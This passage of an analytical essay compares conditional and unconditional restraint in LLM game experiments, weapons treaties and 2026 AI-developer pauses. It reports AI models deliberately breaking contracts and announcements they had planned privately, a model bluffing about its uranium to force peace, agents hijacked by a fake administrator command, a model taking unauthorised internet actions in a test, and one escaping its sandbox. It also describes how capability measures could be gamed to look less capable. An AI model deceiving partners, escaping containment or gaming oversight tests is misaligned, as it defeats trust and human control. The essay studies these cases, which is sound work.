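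The resemblance was weaker among individuals. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The copies of Llama 4 averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Some people persistently cooperated and others persistently defected, while most of the model's copies behaved similarly.

After cooperating, the models also responded to their neighbours' previous moves very differently from the way people did. After defecting, the models on the grid responded in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the models with players that moved at random made the group more varied but did not correct these responses.

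How much a group cooperates is therefore weak evidence of the rules its members follow. Those rules determine whether steady giving, like that of the consistent contributors in Weber and Murnighan's groups, draws others into cooperation. Giving that works with people may fail with a population of models that had looked just as cooperative.

### Promises and announcements

CoopEval's contracts changed the payoffs automatically, but models behave worse when they can break a contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models that played customers scored well against cooperative suppliers, but only by frequently breaking their contracts. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of these breaches as deliberate. The models kept breaking contracts even when the terms became easier to meet. They retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games when a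 partner defected immediately, but they often failed to reciprocate cooperation.

Announcements bind agents even less when no contract enforces them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a public announcement of what they would do in one of six games, each played once, then asked for their real move. The models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time on average, with rates between 29% and 68%. They departed in 73% of cases where they could gain by it without reducing the group's welfare, and in 38% of cases where the gain came at the group's expense. Some departures helped others, as when a model caught fewer fish than announced and kept the stock in a shared lake from collapsing. However, the researchers chose the announcements, so the models were breaking statements they had not decided to make.

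In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose its actual move. Depending on the model and the game, the models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already described more than 90% of the breaches in their private plans.

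One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish brings 5 more points of enjoyment than a cheap one and costs 6 more, but the diner who orders it pays only a fifth of the extra cost, so ordering it always gains that diner 3.8 points. Each diner gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish, but only 2 if all order the expensive one.

When one copy of Llama 4 played with four copies of GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.82 points a round and they averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as if the announcements were binding. GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever anyone had announced. Llama did even worse when it announced last, because it had heard more announcements to believe. The gap persisted for all ten rounds,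 even though every model saw the others' moves and rated their trustworthiness after each round.

Whether an agent keeps its word is a poor guide to whether it shows restraint, unless one also knows what it promised. When GPT and Claude played together, both usually announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2. A group of five Llamas announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one nearly every time. They averaged 2.99 points, despite breaking 98% of their announcements.

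### Non-aggression pacts in war games

In the board game Diplomacy, players can lose territory when someone breaks a promise to them. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including private negotiations. To see how reliable the models were, the researchers followed four of them through eight games each, always as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders.

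| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models kept promises of restraint more often than promises of help. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order. The models often got orders wrong, especially support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals of allies were probably mistakes.

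An attack on a partner is less likely to be a mistake. Even the lowest rate would be high for a lasting pact. If Gemini broke a non-aggression promise with a probability of 19% each turn, independently of earlier turns, the pact would survive five turns about 35% of the time. At Kimi K2's rate, it would survive about 3% of the time. However, the judging was imperfect, and different runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages.

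Models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who were the easiest to attack. As almost every model gained territory, its relations with the other countries worsened, and it came to treat all of them as enemies. This resembles the problem of a rising power that cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger, although growth in this game usually means that another country has already lost territory.

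Negotiation may still have restrained some models. When the players could not communicate, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its allies made it reluctant to take their territory.

A pact also needs a partner that stays in control of its own decisions, because a model that other agents can take over cannot reliably keep even a sincere promise. In a separate test, Turkey faced six hostile countries, all played by Mistral Small. When Turkey sent them a fake administrator's command to obey, their attitude to Turkey improved more than twice as much as it did after the most successful ordinary lies or apologies.

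Other models rarely agree to a pact. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 two-player war games in which each side tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. They accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers.

The rules explain much of this. A ceasefire stopped ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, which then required more uranium. A player that accepted could no longer use its tanks to stop the other from finishing its bomb. Peace ended the game as a draw worth 1 point to each player, compared with 3 for a win and nothing for a loss, so a player with more than a one in three chance of winning did better to refuse. Peace also gave the two players only 2 points in total, one fewer than a victory, whereas mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma increases the total.

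The one peace offer that succeeded came with a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM, which had 11, accepted. Peace ended the match at once, so the match could not show whether either model would have kept the peace. Ricci's sample was also small, and the models did not all face the same opponents.

The only victims in these games were other players, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported the test in August 2026. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its cyber safeguards.

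## Weapons bans and pauses in AI development

A government that signs a weapons ban gives up something its army may need, and an AI developer that pauses gives up part of its lead, whereas language models playing a game risk only points. Governments and AI developers have tried both conditional and unconditional restraint.

### A promise not to use gas first

Both sides used poison gas in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use gas or bacteriological weapons in war, though they could still make and store both. The Protocol applied only between its parties. Many governments narrowed it further with reservations, statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France and Britain, for instance, declared that the ban would stop binding them toward any enemy that broke it, or whose allies did.

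These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first, and the stockpiles made the threat of retaliation credible. The rule resembles grim trigger, since the reservations did not provide for restoring the ban after a breach. The clause about allies also made the ban fragile. Suppose a state is at war with an alliance of ten countries, each with an independent 2% chance of using gas in a given year. If any one of them uses it, the state is free to use gas against all ten. The chance of this happening in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

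Restraint held between the strongest powers in the Second World War. Germany and the Western Allies had large stocks of poison gas, but neither side used it against the other's troops. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would treat a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, yet Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first and threatened to retaliate if an enemy did.

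Victims who could not retaliate had no such protection. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its death camps. These cases fit the first section's formula for weaker parties. Fear of retaliation may not fully explain why the great powers did not use gas against each other, though, because gas also hinders an army that is trying to advance.

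### Bans that survive a breach

Later treaties dropped the condition. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons under any circumstances. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule, also bans use, and allows no reservations to its articles. A member that destroys its stocks can no longer retaliate with chemical weapons. France and Britain have since withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol.

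The two conventions differ in how members can detect cheating. Chemical weapons inspectors check what members declare and watch them destroy it, while the biological convention has no inspectors. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the convention followed within three years. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Nixon's decision did not persuade the Soviet Union to keep the same rule, but the United States gave up little by it because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

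International law also generally distinguishes promises that depend on the other side's compliance from those that do not. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may normally suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party seriously violates it. In a treaty with many parties, a state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Article 60(5) exempts rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. For example, if one army kills its prisoners, the other may not kill prisoners in return.

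A state can therefore stop trading with an offender but must still spare the offender's captured soldiers, who may have had nothing to do with the breach. This duty is close to a rule against aggression toward anyone. It is less clear how far Article 60(5) covers weapons bans, because they regulate how armies fight as well as whom they may harm, so the wording of each ban matters a great deal.

Even an unconditional ban binds a state only while it remains in the treaty. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids members to use anti-personnel landmines even against countries that never joined, such as Russia. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. A member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends, which gives a threatened country a reason to leave before a war starts.

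### Compliance in wartime

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (James Morrow, 2007) examines whether states usually treat their enemies as their enemies treat them, which a few famous cases cannot show. It covers twentieth-century wars between states and rates how well each side followed the law toward the other, on a four-level scale from full compliance to none. The ratings cover nine issues, including chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians. The paper then estimates how each side's rating varied with the enemy's conduct and with whether the two had ratified the relevant treaty.

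Each side's conduct closely followed the enemy's, especially when both had ratified the treaty. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better than those that had not, even when the enemy had not ratified, but this was not true of other governments. Treaties thus seem to help reciprocity work, perhaps because both sides know in advance what counts as a breach.

States complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians. Governments keep tight control of their gas, so if a gas attack happens, the government almost certainly ordered it. But any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner or a villager. If one soldier in 10,000 does so in a month, an army of a million commits 100 killings without any orders. The enemy then has to guess whether the killings were policy or a failure of discipline, much like a tit-for-tat player who cannot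 tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

Morrow's ratings describe whole wars, so they often can't show who broke a rule first. Two enemies may also both behave badly because they hate each other or because the fighting is desperate, without either one copying the other. And governments may ratify the treaties they already intend to obey. *Covenants without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) found no evidence that states that had joined the treaties killed fewer civilians in war than other states. But that finding concerns the treatment of civilians, where Morrow also found the worst record, and it gives no reason to doubt that a mutual threat can prevent the use of gas in battle.

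### The trench truces

The Western Front truces that Axelrod describes were not based on a treaty. In his account, some began because both sides brought up rations at the same hour and neither wanted to go hungry. Snipers fired at one spot on a wall until they made a hole, which showed the men opposite what they could do if the truce broke down. Artillery crews shelled the same place at the same time each day, so their commanders heard the guns and the enemy knew when to take cover.

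The commanders eventually broke the truces by ordering raids. Units could not fake a raid as they could a bombardment, because headquarters expected prisoners or bodies. Each raid killed men on the other side, whose comrades then retaliated.

In *Methodology as Ideology* (2008), the political scientist and statistician Andrew Gelman disputed Axelrod's interpretation, arguing that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma because a man who shoots at the enemy puts himself in danger for no immediate gain. With our payoffs, suppose that firing on a quiet trench is worth 2.5 instead of 5. A unit then does better to hold fire when the enemy also holds fire, even if the two will never meet again. The truce therefore needs no threat of later retaliation, and the question becomes how the commanders got anyone to fight.

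Axelrod would reply that killing enemy soldiers now weakens the enemy for the next battle. That is true, but most of the benefit goes to the army as a whole, while the soldier who fires bears the risk. So Gelman is probably right that the temptation was small. Still, the snipers' displays suggest that the men didn't trust the other side's good sense alone. The truces are good evidence that reciprocity can preserve a peace that both sides already want, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a strong temptation to attack.

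### How AI developers have slowed down

No treaty limits how capable AI models may become, but developers have taken or proposed several steps to slow down. The table classifies the main steps from 2026 as unilateral, conditional or joint. A unilateral step is one that a company takes regardless of what its rivals do.

| Month | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause on its own | End of a unilateral promise |
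| June | Anthropic offers to slow down if every rival does | Conditional |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and puts its largest planned run on hold | Unilateral |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Unilateral, then matched |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unilateral |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls | Joint |
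| November | Anthropic delays its next model and limits the use of new ones | Unilateral |
| November | OpenAI proposes common limits on capability | Joint, not yet agreed |

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. When the company removed that commitment in February, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would not help if competitors kept racing ahead. The June offer explicitly made a pause conditional on rivals pausing too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls the offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

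OpenAI's August slowdown came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, while it secured its research systems. OpenAI later said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

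Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last at least six weeks, or longer if safety work went too slowly (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller research projects continue. The company is also holding back the general release of some models until it can better prevent misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

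Under the September accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the controls, and report to a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. An older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, went much further. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and the others would also pause related work.

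### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI speeds up its own development. In its model, Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is small mainly because other research continues during the pause.

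A waiting period before new models can help with research has a larger effect, because it slows each round of improvement. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept its 14-day rule while AI took over AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

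Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that time. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but this one suggests that a short pause by one company does more to show willingness than to gain time.

### Limits that rivals can check

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious joint rule on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such a rule needs a measure of capability that every company interprets the same way.

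OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gives its logarithm for several models, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the last model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

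On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. All three objections matter because a company that promises to stop at a limit if the others do has to know whether they have stopped, and a poor measure can make a rival appear to be keeping the agreement when it is not.

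OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. This also explains the third objection, since a company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without appearing to cross it.

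Companies usually want high scores on AI tests, but under a limit they would want to look less capable than they are. A company could game the test by leaving similar text out of its training data, so that its model predicted the test badly while doing well at everything else. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also affect the score. If one company's tokens are 10% longer on average, the same ability to predict text gives a score of 0.77 instead of 0.70. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would also need a common test. OpenAI reported its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.

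Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including that companies are hard to compare and that the measure omits advances outside pretraining. Even an imperfect measure can support restraint. By the earlier calculation for partly transparent agents, a test that clears honest companies 90% of the time is accurate enough if it clears cheating ones no more than 45% of the time. This calculation assumes that the cheating companies have not studied how to pass the test.

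Evaluators inside a company could check its conduct more directly. Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, proposed giving them roughly the access that employees have, so they could see whether the company follows its stated practices. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that this was the first of three steps, to be followed by agreement between companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Evaluators could also confirm the original date of Anthropic's delayed training run, which Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can do. However, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far given evaluators less than full access because they have trade secrets to protect.

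### Moving first or waiting for others

A company that slows down first can find out whether others will follow while deciding in advance how much to give up, as in Osgood's graduated concessions. The evidence from 2026 is encouraging for steps that require little sacrifice. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and Anthropic published its perplexity figures within days of OpenAI's proposal. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman has also argued that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting.

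A company that pauses first may also lose less than it seems, because a model that escapes can harm the company that built it. Some pauses would then make sense whatever rivals did. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its delay, but that is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, because a major index was adding the stock at the same time, which forced some funds to buy it.

Lifland would apply the same approach on a much larger scale. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. His group hopes for a joint pause of a couple of years with measures to prevent cheating, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

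The case for waiting rests on how short the leads are. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. If one company stops for longer than its lead, its rivals overtake it and it loses influence over how others develop AI. Lifland himself thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no company or country could provide alone. A company that has already paused also has less to offer in return for a rival's restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort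 to build the tools for slowing down together.

Governments have so far given little sign that they would follow. After Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The essay had called for both restraint and tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which helps explain why Beijing did not treat it as a concession. Even a sincere agreement would face the commitment problem, since whichever side pulled ahead might no longer want to keep it.

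The case for waiting until rivals agree is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because a company could lose its whole lead during a long pause. Small steps that rivals can verify, such as admitting evaluators, are worth taking first. For anything larger, a company can make a conditional offer, but it should choose the condition carefully. Suppose each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining a slowdown. An offer that requires all five has only a 33% chance of taking effect. One that requires at least three has a 94% chance, but the company must accept that up to two rivals may keep racing. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Until he does, his rivals cannot know whether their restraint would persuade Anthropic to stop.
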